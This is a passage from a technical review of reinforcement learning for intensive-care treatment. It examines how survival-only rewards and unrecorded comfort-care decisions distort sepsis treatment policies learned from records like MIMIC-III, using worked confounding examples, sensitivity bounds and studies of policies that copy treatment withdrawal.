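| Full treatment | −0.94 | −1 | Continue |
| Comfort care | −0.5 | −0.1 | Stop |

If the reward does not include the goal g, each action in a given state has a single Q-value, so the actions have a single ranking. The Q-value of continuing must be higher than that of stopping for the first patient and lower for the second, so no pair of Q-values is right for both. This is true of any reward that ignores the goal, including one that adds points for blood pressure or organ function, and more data would not change it.

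Adding the goal to the patient's state is not enough if the reward still depends only on survival. The program could then distinguish the two patients, but it would recommend continuing for both, because continuing would be worth −0.94 and stopping −1 in each case.

The opposite partial fix, in which the reward depends on the patient's goal but the policy does not receive the goal as an input, can harm patients under full treatment. Such a policy can at best maximise the average reward across all patients in the same state. In the example, continuing life support gains 0.06 for a patient under full treatment and loses 0.4 for one on comfort care. Once more than 13% of the patients in the state are on comfort care, the policy with the highest average reward stops life support for all of them. The distress figures are invented, and a designer would have to decide how much distress equals a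 given chance of survival. Different figures would change the 13% threshold but would not remove the conflict between the two groups.

Using only two goals is also a simplification. For instance, a decision to withhold further treatment is easier to write as a limit on the allowed doses than as a reward. The goal can change during a stay, too, so g has to be the current goal at each step.

### What patients value besides survival

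Even patients who want full treatment usually want it to achieve a certain kind of recovery. *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002) reports the answers of 226 people aged 60 or over with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. Nearly all (98.7%) would accept a low-burden treatment that restored their current health if the alternative was death. Of those, 11.2% would refuse if the treatment were highly burdensome, 74.4% if they would survive with severe functional impairment, and 88.8% if they would survive with severe cognitive impairment. A risk of impairment also deterred more people than a risk of death did. A survival reward gives the same +1 whether patients return to their current health or survive with severe impairment.

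Some patients consider certain outcomes worse than death. CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, written by one of the researchers, describes a survey of 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital in 2015 and 2016. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 68.9% rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67.2% gave that rating to needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9% to needing care around the clock. But *Worse than death?* (Albert, 2016), a palliative care physician's summary of the survey, reports that fewer than 15% gave such ratings to using a wheelchair, being confined to home or having constant moderate pain.

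These ratings make the formula fail in a different way than burden does. If the likely form of survival is worth less to the patient than death, a treatment that raises the chance of survival makes the expected outcome worse. The survival reward would still score the treatment higher as that chance rose.

There are good reasons not to read the ratings literally. The researcher cautions that people asked about a single impairment tend to exaggerate its importance, and that people often adapt to conditions they had expected to find intolerable. *Surrogate Wars* cites a finding that 92% of patients with a severe spinal cord injury were glad to be alive, while just 18% of physicians thought they would feel that way after such an injury. Preferences also change. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, describes a study in which more than a third of outpatients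 with advanced heart, lung or kidney disease changed their minds about CPR or ventilation at least once in a year.

The treatment people receive is also an unreliable guide to what they wanted. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, asked 5,373 older Americans to imagine being seriously ill at the end of life. One scenario involved constant severe pain, and the other an inability to speak, walk or recognise people. In both scenarios, 69% would reject life-prolonging treatment and 9.9% would accept it. Their answers were not associated with how often they later entered intensive care or received life-prolonging treatment. The hypothetical answers may not have predicted real choices, or the preferences may never have reached the clinicians. In either case, a program could not infer the patients' values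 from the treatment they received.

A reward for comfort alone would fail many people too. In *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* (2025), Kenny, Street and Hall asked Australian adults to choose between descriptions of cancer patients' last months. Among the 1,070 whose answers showed a consistent pattern, 33.5% favoured longer survival however the patient spent the time, and another 17.9% strongly opposed palliative care. A further 26.1% would give up some survival to avoid time in hospital or incapacity, and 22.5% strongly favoured palliative care. These were members of the public judging hypothetical patients, but *Admission to intensive care*, a 2026 article on very old patients, describes a similar division. Many place a high value on life and want intensive care, while others consider permanent dependency worse than death.

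### Where mortality is a sound target

Nearly everyone wants to avoid death, and recording a death takes little judgment. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) consider survival rewards simpler than rewards built from clinical scores and less prone to misspecification, where the reward measures something other than what the designer wants. In their example, a program that chooses which tests to order and is penalised for bad results might skip blood tests that would show an infection getting worse. It could not avoid a penalty for death by skipping tests.

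Patients also often rate death as the most important outcome. In *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials*, which concerned COVID-19, patients and their families rated it the most important outcome for research, just ahead of respiratory failure. In *Patient preferences for outcomes in critical care trials (OPTICS)*, a much smaller survey of older citizens, however, 24 of 27 respondents would accept a therapy with higher mortality if survivors had a better quality of life. The surveys used different questions, and a person can consider death the most important outcome yet accept a somewhat higher risk of it in exchange for a better recovery.

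The case for a survival reward is strongest in the first hours of septic shock. The infection may be curable, the patient or family has usually agreed to intensive care in the hope of recovery, and most patients live. In the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III group, 81% were alive at 90 days, far above the 30% that the median former patient in Donaldson's study required. Clinicians at that stage are also usually choosing between doses. Two doses of norepinephrine impose nearly the same burden, so c roughly cancels out of the comparison. If survivors can expect a similar recovery on either dose, the one with the higher chance of survival is the right choice. But c matters when one option is to stop treatment.

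Whether a survival reward suits a patient depends on whether survival is still the goal. Time since admission is a poor guide to when that changes, because doctors first limit treatment within a day for many patients aged 80 or over. Nanayakkara restricts the survival objective to problems in which reducing mortality is the main aim, and adds that "not all survivors are the same", since many face readmission and a shorter life. The AI Clinician receives the same +100 for a patient who is alive on a ventilator at day 90 as for one who has gone home well.

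Mortality is also less objective than it seems when people decide whether to continue life support. That decision, which the treatment under study does not dictate, partly determines when a patient dies and sometimes whether they die at all. *Methodological management of end-of-life decision data in intensive care studies* reviewed 178 randomised trials that used death in intensive care as an outcome. Only 35% reported how they had dealt with end-of-life decisions, and their methods often carried a high risk of bias.

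Some newer trial measures also count the burden of treatment. One is the number of days a patient spends alive and free of organ support, but it still gives death the worst possible value, as *Optimizing endpoints in early phase clinical trials of acute respiratory distress syndrome* explains. A patient who dies in distress therefore receives the same score as one who dies comfortably. *Quality of death* (2004) raises the related concern that survival adjusted for quality of life can undervalue good care of the dying, especially when researchers count only the short time the care lasts.

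## How an unrecorded change of goals distorts the estimated value of treatment

A program estimates each treatment's effect from records. When the goal of care influenced clinicians but was not recorded, those estimates are wrong, which adds to the problem caused by the survival reward. A drug that does nothing can appear to save lives, and the program may then recommend it to patients under full treatment as well.

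Statisticians call this *confounding*, the distortion of an estimated treatment effect by something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Ren and Liao call the version caused by comfort care the "palliative confounder".

### How the estimate mixes patients with different goals

Let G be the goal of care, either full treatment or comfort care, and let s be a recorded state that does not include G. G affects the action, because clinicians give vasopressors to most patients under full treatment and to few on comfort care. It also affects survival, because staff may remove the ventilator, stop dialysis and withhold CPR when a patient is on comfort care.

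If clinicians gave treatment a to every patient in the state, the average value would be

Q(s, a) = Σ P(g | s) × Q(s, a, g)

The sum runs over the two goals. P(g | s) is the share of patients in the state who have goal g, and Q(s, a, g) is the value of the treatment for them. A policy that has to choose without knowing G needs this average. But the records show the result of a only for patients who received it, so the program estimates something else:

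Q̂(s, a) = Σ P(g | s, a) × Q(s, a, g)

The weights are now the shares of each goal among patients who received a. Bayes' rule gives them:

P(g | s, a) = P(a | s, g) × P(g | s) / P(a | s)

Here P(a | s, g) is how often clinicians choose action a in state s for patients with goal g, and P(a | s) is how often they choose it for all patients in that state. If clinicians give a drug mainly to patients under full treatment, those patients will be overrepresented among the people who received it. The Q-values for giving and not giving the drug will then average over different mixtures of patients.

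For example, take 1,000 patients in one recorded state and a vasopressor that has no effect on survival:

| Goal | Patients | Received the drug | Did not receive it | Survival either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 600 | 540 (90%) | 60 | 30% |
| Comfort care | 400 | 20 (5%) | 380 | 2% |

Of the 560 patients who received the drug, we expect 162 survivors from the full-treatment group and 0.4 from the comfort care group, a survival rate of 29.0%. Of the 440 who did not receive it, we expect 18 and 7.6 survivors respectively, a rate of 5.8%. The drug appears to raise survival by 23 percentage points, although it has no effect on survival. The difference arises because 96% of the patients who received the drug were under full treatment, compared with 14% of those who did not.

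If everyone or no one received the drug, 18.8% would survive. With two goals, the error in the estimated survival for an action is

[P(full | s, a) − P(full | s)] × (survival under full treatment − survival under comfort care)

For giving the drug, the error is (0.964 − 0.6) × 0.28, an overestimate of 10.2 percentage points. For withholding it, the error is (0.136 − 0.6) × 0.28, an underestimate of 13.0 points. The error disappears if clinicians treat both groups alike or if both groups survive equally often. It does not depend on the number of patients, so a database ten times the size would make the estimates look more precise without making them less wrong.

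The estimate for the clinicians' own policy is correct. They gave the drug to 56% of patients, and 0.56 × 29.0% + 0.44 × 5.8% is 18.8%. But a new policy that gives the drug to everyone gets an estimate of 29.0%, so it seems to save ten more patients per 100 than the clinicians did.

In real patients, stopping a vasopressor can itself hasten death. The observed gap would then combine a true effect with the distortion, and the records alone don't show how much each contributes.

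### How the error reaches earlier decisions

The Bellman equation spreads an error in one state's value to the decisions that lead to that state. In the example, which uses the AI Clinician's scale of +100 for survival and −100 for death, giving the drug has a Q-value of −42.0 and not giving it has a Q-value of −88.4. If the policy picks the action with the higher Q-value, the state's estimated value is −42.0, but its true value is −62.4.

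Suppose that in an earlier state, treatment A leads to the state in the example, with the same mix of goals. Treatment B leads to a different state, where everyone is under full treatment and 25% survive, for a value of −50. With a discount of 0.99, the program values A at −41.6 and B at −49.5, so it chooses A. But the true value of A is −61.8, and about six more patients in every 100 die than would have died under B. The program made the wrong choice because it misjudged a useless drug that the patients had not yet received.

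The error shrinks at earlier steps, because only some patients go on to reach the distorted state. If only a fifth of the patients given A reached it, A's value would be too high by 4 points instead of 20. But the transition probabilities are estimated from the same records, which mix patients with different goals, so each step can add its own error.

The problem is worse for methods that compare whole sequences of treatments. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy case in which the treatments do nothing and a hidden factor, present in half of all patients, completely determines the outcome. Clinicians choose a certain treatment slightly more often when the factor is present. If they choose it 59% of the time with the factor and 41% without, patients who received it once have a success rate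 of 59%. Among those who received it ten times in a row, the odds of success are about 38 to 1, so always choosing that treatment appears to work 97% of the time, although the true rate is 50%.

In the vasopressor example, patients who go without the drug for two consecutive steps are even more likely to be on comfort care. If goals stay the same and clinicians make a fresh decision at each step, the share of untreated patients who are under full treatment goals drops from 14% after one step to 2% after two. The drug's false benefit grows from 23 to 27 percentage points. It can't exceed 28 points, the difference in survival between patients under full treatment and those on comfort care.

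### Sicker patients get more treatment

Severity of illness distorts the estimates in the opposite direction. Clinicians give more treatment to patients who look worse, and those patients die more often. If the recorded state omits part of the difference in severity, treatment will appear to cause deaths. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates an intensive care unit in which doctors can see a patient's frailty but the data do not include it. Frail patients receive aggressive treatment more often than others with the same recorded measurements.

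Suppose a state contains equal numbers of sicker and less sick patients, all under full treatment. In the sicker group 40% survive, and in the less sick group 80% survive. Clinicians give a useless drug to 80% of the sicker group and 20% of the less sick group. Survival is then 48% among patients who received the drug and 72% among those who did not. The drug appears to kill 24 of every 100 patients who receive it, which is almost the reverse of the comfort care example.

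Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, concluded that this kind of confounding biases learned policies towards inaction. They used 21,189 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps, giving 335,703 state transitions. Each action combined one of five fluid levels with one of six vasopressor levels. The reward was +1 for discharge and −1 for death.

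Liu and colleagues resampled the patients 100 times, estimated the Q-values each time, and rejected every action whose values were significantly lower than those of the best one, so more than one action could remain acceptable. By this test, clinicians' actions were suboptimal in 69.9% of cases, at a stated confidence of 99%.

That figure is weak evidence that clinicians chose badly. Resampling measures how much the estimates vary between samples of patients, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect bias in the data. The test also treats the 100 runs as independent observations, so more runs would make smaller differences significant without adding any patients.

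The policies themselves show signs of the bias. The researchers compared the program's recommendations with those of the clinicians, a random policy, and a minimal policy that always gave no vasopressor and the lowest level of fluid. For both treatments, the program's recommendations were closest to the minimal policy, whose estimated value did not differ significantly from that of the clinicians' policy. Sepsis patients, some of them in shock, are unlikely to do as well with almost no treatment, so confounding by severity is a reasonable explanation. In septic shock, however, the program recommended the largest volumes of fluid more often than clinicians gave them.

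Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by making the patients within each state more alike. They used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combinations of recorded features that correlated most strongly with the treatment given, the stage of sepsis and whether the patient died. They then sorted patients into 200 states using the five strongest combinations. Before this change, patients in shock and patients not in shock could share a state while receiving very different vasopressor doses, a sign that clinicians were using information the state lacked. Afterwards, the doses within a state were much more similar.

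Reweighting should reduce confounding by anything the recorded features reflect, but it cannot restore information that nobody recorded. The features do include the fluids and vasopressors given over the previous 12 hours, which may partly reflect the goal of care. In the worked example, suppose the state also showed whether each patient had received the drug at the previous step, and that everyone survived that step with their goal unchanged. The false benefit would fall from 23 points to 7 among patients who had received the drug, but it would still be 20 among those who had not. Treatment history also does not reflect a new goal at the step when clinicians first act on it.

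The team also tried an intermediate reward, equal to the fall in a patient's predicted risk of death over each four-hour step. With this reward, the share of clinicians' actions that the program rejected fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is closer to clinicians' goal of stabilising the patient in the short term. But the program also recommended less treatment than before. Its average recommended fluid fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per step, and it recommended vasopressors less often in sepsis and septic shock. The better agreement with clinicians doesn't show, then, that the bias towards inaction had shrunk.

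### Why the direction of the error has to be measured

Both distortions can occur in the same state, for example if comfort care patients replace some of the patients in the mixture of sicker and less sick patients above. Of the comfort care patients, 5% receive the drug and 2% survive. The drug still has no effect on anyone.

| Share on comfort care | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | Apparent effect of the drug |
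|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 72% | 24 more deaths per 100 |
| 10% | 47% | 60% | 12 more deaths per 100 |
| 23% | 47% | 47% | None |
| 40% | 45% | 33% | 12 fewer deaths per 100 |

A program trained on such data could undervalue vasopressors early in the stay, when few patients are on comfort care, and overvalue them close to death, when many are. This could explain why Liu and colleagues found a bias towards inaction over whole stays, while Nanayakkara and colleagues' agents recommended extra vasopressors near death. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies also used different states, actions and algorithms.

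In the row for 23%, the two errors happen to cancel, and the estimate is correct. If a researcher removed the comfort care patients from this state but did not adjust for severity, the drug would appear to cause 24 deaths per 100, so correcting only one error can make an estimate worse. To find the direction of the net error, a researcher would need to know, for each type of state, how many patients had each combination of goal and severity, how often clinicians treated each group, and how often each group survived.

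### What the records can show when the goal is missing

When the goal is not recorded, the data in the worked example fit several explanations equally well. In one, there is no hidden difference between patients and the drug saves 23 in every 100. In another, patients' goals differ and the drug saves nobody. Both predict 560 treated patients with 29.0% survival and 440 untreated patients with 5.8%, so no algorithm can determine which is correct from these data alone. The data can still be used to calculate a range that contains the true effect.

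The widest range requires almost no assumptions. About 162 of the 560 treated patients survived. If the other 440 had also received the drug, anywhere from none to all of them might have survived, so the survival rate if everyone received it lies between 16.2% and 60.2%. By the same reasoning, the survival rate if no one received it lies between 2.6% and 58.6%. The drug's effect could therefore be anywhere from 58 more survivors per 100 patients to 42 fewer.

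Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, extend bounds of this kind to sequences of treatments. They prove that their bounds are the exact lowest and highest values compatible with the records and their assumptions. The main assumption is that a hidden factor, such as a brief flare of symptoms, affects only the current treatment and the next state. This excludes lasting factors such as chronic frailty, and it would also exclude a goal of care that persists for days.

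*Sensitivity analysis* narrows the range by limiting how strongly the hidden factor can influence treatment. The method in Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, works as follows:

1. Estimate π(a | s), how often clinicians chose each action in each state. In the example, π is 0.56 for giving the drug and 0.44 for withholding it.
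2. Choose a number Λ of at least 1. The method assumes that knowing the hidden factor would change the odds of an action by at most a factor of Λ in either direction. A Λ of 1 means that the factor has no influence.
3. Convert Λ into limits on the patients' weights. The true value of an action is a weighted average of the observed outcomes, in which each patient's weight is π(a | s) / π(a | s, u) and u is the hidden factor. These weights are unknown, but they must average 1 and lie between α = π + (1 − π)/Λ and β = π + (1 − π)Λ.
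4. Find the worst case by giving bad outcomes as much weight as the limits allow. The best case gives the extra weight to good outcomes.
5. Start at the last step of the treatment sequence and work backwards, putting the worst-case values into the Bellman equation instead of the ordinary ones. To learn a policy, choose the action with the highest worst-case value in each state.

Suppose Λ is 2.48. For giving the drug, α is 0.56 + 0.44/2.48, or 0.737. In the worst case every survivor has this weight, so survival is 0.737 × 29.0%, or 21.4%. For withholding the drug, β is 0.44 + 0.56 × 2.48, or 1.829, and best-case survival is 1.829 × 5.8%, or 10.6%. An analyst would conclude that the drug saves at least about 11 patients in every 100, even after allowing for a hidden factor.

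That conclusion is false because a Λ of 2.48 is too small. The odds of receiving the drug are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the state as a whole, but 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, for patients on comfort care. These differ by a factor of about 24.2, so Λ has to be at least that large to cover the hidden goal. The table shows what happens to the bounds as it grows:

| Λ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if no one does | Lives saved by the drug per 100 patients |
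|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0% | 5.8% | 23 |
| 2.48 | 21.4% to 47.6% | 3.9% to 10.6% | 11 to 44 |
| 5 | 18.8% to 54.0% | 3.2% to 18.9% | 0 to 51 |
| 24.2 | 16.8% to 58.9% | 2.7% to 56.4% | −40 to 56 |
| No limit | 16.2% to 60.2% | 2.6% to 58.6% | −42 to 58 |

The apparent benefit remains until Λ reaches about 5, the ratio of the two observed survival rates. At Λ = 24.2, the bounds are valid but hardly narrower than those with no limit.

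The value 2.48 comes from Bruns-Smith and Zhou's study of sepsis treatment in MIMIC-III. They removed each recorded variable from the state in turn and calculated how much the odds of treatment changed. The 90th percentile of these changes corresponded to a Λ of 1.42 and the 99th to 2.48. This calibration assumes that a hidden factor is unlikely to matter more than the most important recorded ones. That may be sensible for a missing laboratory test, but it is a poor guide to an agreement to stop life support, which can decide whether a patient receives a vasopressor at all. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes the choice of Λ as unresolved and says it may require substantial knowledge of the field.

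The method also assumes that hidden factors are *memoryless*, meaning the recorded state contains everything from the past that helps predict the current hidden factor. A comfort care decision usually lasts, so yesterday's goal helps predict today's even when the vital signs are the same. Bruns-Smith and Zhou recognise the general problem and suggest adding earlier states and treatments to the current state. In their MIMIC-III data, adding two earlier steps improved predictions of the next state, and adding a third could reduce the remaining error by at most 2.4%.

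This check is not very sensitive to hidden goals because it averages over all patients, few of whom may be on comfort care at any moment, and tests whether history predicts the next state. A persistent goal should show up more clearly in a test of whether past doses predict the next dose, which Bruns-Smith and Zhou mention but did not run. If the assumption fails, they recommend better measurement or a different type of model rather than their own method.

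Their results also show that a policy that is cautious in this sense may give more treatment. As Λ rose, the policy recommended vasopressors for more patients, and fluids alone or little treatment for fewer. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that this fits clinical research on the risks of excess fluid. But the analysis treats hidden influences in both directions alike, so it would not specifically correct an overestimate caused by comfort care.

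### Other assumptions, and models that disagree

Namkoong and colleagues use another restriction on the hidden factor, assuming that it affects only one decision, at a known time. They simulated sepsis patients whose doctors used unrecorded information to decide whether to start antibiotics but followed standard protocols afterwards. Their measure of confounding, Γ, compares the odds of treatment between two values of the hidden factor. The simulated data had a true Γ of 5. Their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better until the assumed Γ reached 5.6, whereas a simpler bound stopped showing this at 1.75. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), bounds that allow confounding at every decision stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5.

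In the worked example, the odds of receiving the drug are 9 under full treatment and 1/19 under comfort care, so Γ is 171. The assumption of a single decision doesn't fit well either. A family and doctor may agree to stop treatment in one conversation, but that conversation affects every later dose, and the data don't show when it took place.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact bounds on a policy's long-run value when a hidden factor is fixed for each patient or drawn afresh at each step. These bounds could cover a patient who had refused life support before admission. They don't cover hidden factors that past treatment influences, such as a family's agreement to comfort care, which often comes because treatment has failed. Kallus and Zhou warn that allowing such factors without restriction could make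 the bounds exponentially wider as the number of steps grows. A 2025 method by Tan, which Alvarez and Ferrando discuss, allows hidden factors that depend on the past, but it still requires a limit on their strength at every step.

A more practical approach measures how much the possible explanations of the data differ. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) train several models that all fit the same records, each with its own hidden variable. The variance in an action's Q-value across these models is its "delphic uncertainty", and the learning algorithm subtracts a multiple of it from the action's value. In the worked example, the survival gap might be due to the drug in one model and to a hidden difference between patients in another, so the Q-values would vary widely.

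In a sepsis simulation where the data omitted whether patients had diabetes, this uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment that the omission confounded. Pace and colleagues then took records from more than 33,000 real intensive care stays and hid variables such as age and diagnosis, so they could later use those variables to evaluate the policies. With 14 variables hidden, their method scored 62.2, compared with 59.3 for the same algorithm without the penalty. With nothing hidden, the scores were 67.6 and 68.2, a difference within the margin of error.

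They measured confounding as the largest ratio between the probabilities of an action under two values of the hidden variable. For the worked example this is 0.90/0.05, or 18, close to the 16.3 for trauma and 19.0 for gastrointestinal diagnoses in their data. Hiding those variables gave the method an advantage of 2.2 and 3.5 points, so it might help somewhat with hidden goals too. But the reward in these experiments was for avoiding circulatory failure, and they did not test for comfort care. The method also doesn't guarantee a valid range, because it tries only some of the models that could fit the data.

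A researcher who suspects comfort care in particular can ask how common it would have to be to explain the drug's apparent benefit. Suppose, as in the worked example, that 5% of comfort care patients receive the drug and 2% survive. If they make up 40% of patients in the state, subtracting them from both groups leaves 30% survival with or without the drug, which is the correct answer. If the researcher instead assumes a share of 30%, the drug still appears to save 17 in every 100 full-treatment patients, while at 42% it appears to kill 13. Because so few full-treatment patients went without the drug, a small error in the assumed share greatly changes their estimated survival. National averages are too rough for this purpose, so the share would have to come from the patients' own charts.

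## When a policy copies decisions to stop treatment

When the data don't show that a patient's goals of care have changed, a vasopressor can look better than it is, so a program that maximises estimated value will recommend too much of it. But many offline methods also keep the policy close to what clinicians did. Clinicians stop vasopressors for patients on comfort care, and a policy that copies them without data on patients' goals may stop the drug for patients who want full treatment.

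### Why offline methods stay close to clinicians

Q-values are least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, because few records show what followed. A program that picks the treatment with the highest Q-value therefore tends to pick ones whose values are overestimated. To reduce this error, researchers discourage the program from choosing treatments that are rare in the data.

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, ignores rewards and trains a program to predict the clinician's dose from the patient's state. *Batch-constrained Q-learning* compares Q-values only for treatments that clinicians were reasonably likely to give in that state. *Conservative Q-learning* lowers the Q-values of treatments that are rare or absent in the data. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a thesis from the University of California,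 Los Angeles, examines all three.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, clinicians gave the vasopressor to 90% of patients under full treatment and 5% of those on comfort care. A cloned policy that isn't given the treatment goal gives it to patients in both groups 56% of the time. This harms nobody in that example, because the drug has no effect. But if the drug raised survival under full treatment from 20% to 30%, cutting its use from 90% to 56% would mean that about three more of every 100 of those patients would die. A cloned policy that always recommends the clinicians' most common choice would give the drug to everyone in this state, but to no one if more than 47% of the patients were on comfort care.

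Other methods mix imitation with estimated value. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains a policy with *advantage-weighted regression*, which imitates clinicians but gives more weight to actions with better estimated results. Its ideal solution is

π(a | s) ∝ π_c(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / β)

where π_c is the clinicians' policy and a larger β means closer imitation. With the example's distorted Q-values of −42.0 for giving the drug and −88.4 for withholding it, the policy gives the drug 93% of the time if β is 20 and 76% of the time if β is 50. As β grows, the figure falls towards 56%. No setting suits both groups of patients.

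Adding earlier doses to the input makes the imitation more accurate overall but adds a risk. If treatment goals stayed the same and every patient survived to the next step, a cloned policy that also received the previous dose would give the drug 87% of the time to patients who had just had it and 17% of the time to those who had not. If clinicians paused a full-treatment patient's infusion for one step, the patient would look like someone on comfort care, and the policy would probably leave the drug off. If the policy controlled the pump, it would then receive its own omission as the previous dose at the next step.

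A *decision transformer* has some protection against this. It uses the type of neural network found in language models to predict the next dose from earlier states, earlier doses and the total reward still to come. The operator sets that reward to the value for survival. In the example, 180 of the 188 expected survivors were under full treatment, so a model that reproduces what clinicians did for survivors would give the drug 86% of the time. If the operator instead enters the recorded reward of a patient who died, the model will reproduce the treatment of dying patients.

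### A model that gave less treatment as lactate rose

Ren and Liao presented the most direct evidence of this failure at the American Medical Informatics Association's annual symposium in November 2026. They call it *toxic mimicry* when a policy learns harmful patterns in the records as if they were good treatment, and recommends less support when guidelines call for more.

Ren and Liao trained two models on adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III. Each uses up to 24 hours of data, in four-hour steps, to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses. MedDT is a decision transformer trained to match the clinicians' doses. HCT-RL is trained with conservative Q-learning and some imitation, and does not receive earlier doses as input.

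Ren and Liao tested the models by changing only the patients' lactate measurements. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and sepsis guidelines recommend using it to guide resuscitation. Ren and Liao set every test patient's lactate to the same level at all steps and calculated the average treatment each model recommended. They did this for 15 levels, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above it.

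HCT-RL recommended more treatment at each higher lactate level, ending about 10% above its starting point. MedDT's recommendations fell to about 15% below their starting point at moderate to high lactate and partly recovered at extreme values. For MedDT, the rank correlation between lactate and treatment was −0.67. Ren and Liao argue that severely raised lactate often coincides with a move to palliative care, and that MedDT learned from the resulting drop in doses to recommend less treatment when lactate is high.

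The abstract describes this result as a fall in vasopressor dose, but the test measured the combined size of the fluid and vasopressor doses, so the fall may have been in either. The curves come from one of five training runs, and Ren and Liao say the variation between runs needs more study. They also don't state which future reward they gave MedDT during the tests, and that reward could determine whether MedDT reproduced the treatment of survivors or of dying patients.

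The test also creates unusual records, because raising only the lactate of a mildly ill patient produces a history of severe metabolic distress with little or no treatment. In real records, that combination may well be a sign of comfort care, so MedDT's response could be reasonable given the artificial history. HCT-RL can't detect the combination because it doesn't receive earlier doses.

In another test, Ren and Liao measured only the vasopressor dose as they lowered each patient's blood pressure, first by itself and then with a rising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased the dose more steeply in the second case, while MedDT responded almost identically in both. When they applied the models to MIMIC-IV without retraining, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure if heart rate and lactate were also worsening. This result is closer to the failure they describe, but they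 did not repeat the lactate test on MIMIC-IV.

The results also do not establish that comfort care was the cause. Ren and Liao did not use code status, and the two models differ in several ways besides access to earlier doses. When HCT-RL is trained to imitate clinicians, errors count 21 times as heavily if the clinician gave an active dose, which discourages it from copying any zero dose, whatever the reason for it. HCT-RL also gives more weight to doses that clinicians rarely chose in a given state. Ren and Liao intended this to reduce the influence of palliative withdrawal, but it increases that influence where withdrawal is the less common choice.

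### The right decision for a different patient

Ren and Liao list treatment withdrawal during the move to comfort care among the "harmful patterns" that a model can copy. That description is too broad, because stopping treatment may have been what the patient wanted. The harm comes when a policy applies the same decision to another patient with similar measurements.

For the same reason, passing the lactate test doesn't make a policy safe for everyone. HCT-RL's recommendations rise with lactate on average, and the model has no input that would exempt a patient whose family has agreed to stop treatment. Yan et al.'s *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* proposes adding limits based on medical knowledge of safe physiological ranges. Such limits could stop a policy from copying decisions to withdraw treatment, but they could also treat the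 expected fall in blood pressure during comfort care as a violation.

Ren and Liao warn that toxic mimicry could worsen undertreatment of disadvantaged groups if palliative transitions are more frequent among them. In the United States, the pattern for severe brain injury is the opposite. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral*, a study of 4,121 patients, found that after adjustment for risk, the odds of withdrawal were about half as high for Black patients as for White patients, and about 0.6 times as high for Hispanic patients. A policy trained on such records could still harm Black and Hispanic patients by applying to them a withdrawal rate derived mostly from White patients.

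### Withdrawal depends on the hospital

Imitation assumes that clinicians' decisions are worth copying. If one hospital would limit treatment and another would continue it for similar patients, a policy trained at either hospital learns local custom along with medical judgment.

*Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* (Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues, 2026) examined 136,236 American admissions from 2014 and 2015. Across the 162 units with at least 100 admissions, the share of patients with a treatment limitation documented in the first 24 hours ranged from zero to 27.5%. The researchers compared the fifth of units with the most limitations to the fifth with the fewest, weighting patients so that the two groups matched on 12 characteristics, including age, severity and cancer. The limitation rates still differed, at 16.5% and 5.7%.

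Most of these limitations covered only resuscitation, so they would not have stopped a vasopressor. Some units may also document decisions more thoroughly than others, and the 12 characteristics don't include patients' wishes or religion. But studies of other conditions also find large differences. *Limitation of life-sustaining therapies in critically ill patients with COVID-19* estimates that 95% of centres would have rates between 4.7% and 29.1%. In *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-supporting treatment in cervical spinal cord injury*, the recorded features of patients and hospitals explained only 5.8% of the variation in withdrawal between hospitals.

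Withdrawal practice can also change over time within a country. Chapalain, Huet and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital mortality, withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy decisions and early secondary brain insults*, followed 45,684 patients with traumatic brain injury in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Doctors decided to withdraw treatment from 7.5% of them in 2009–10 and 19.7% in 2023–24, and the rise remained after adjustment for age and other measured factors. Just over half of the decisions came in the first three days. The researchers found no similar trend in sepsis, so there may be no such rise among the patients in most treatment-policy studies. Still, both MIMIC databases come from one hospital, and a policy that imitates its clinicians copies their threshold for stopping treatment in the years the data cover.

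### Prognoses that come true because care stops

Doctors often limit treatment because they expect the patient to die. *Burying our mistakes*, an article on severe brain injury, cites several studies in which decisions to limit treatment correlated strongly with a physician's prediction that the patient was unlikely to survive, for example with a chance below 10%. If the patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the death seems to confirm the prediction, whether or not it was correct.

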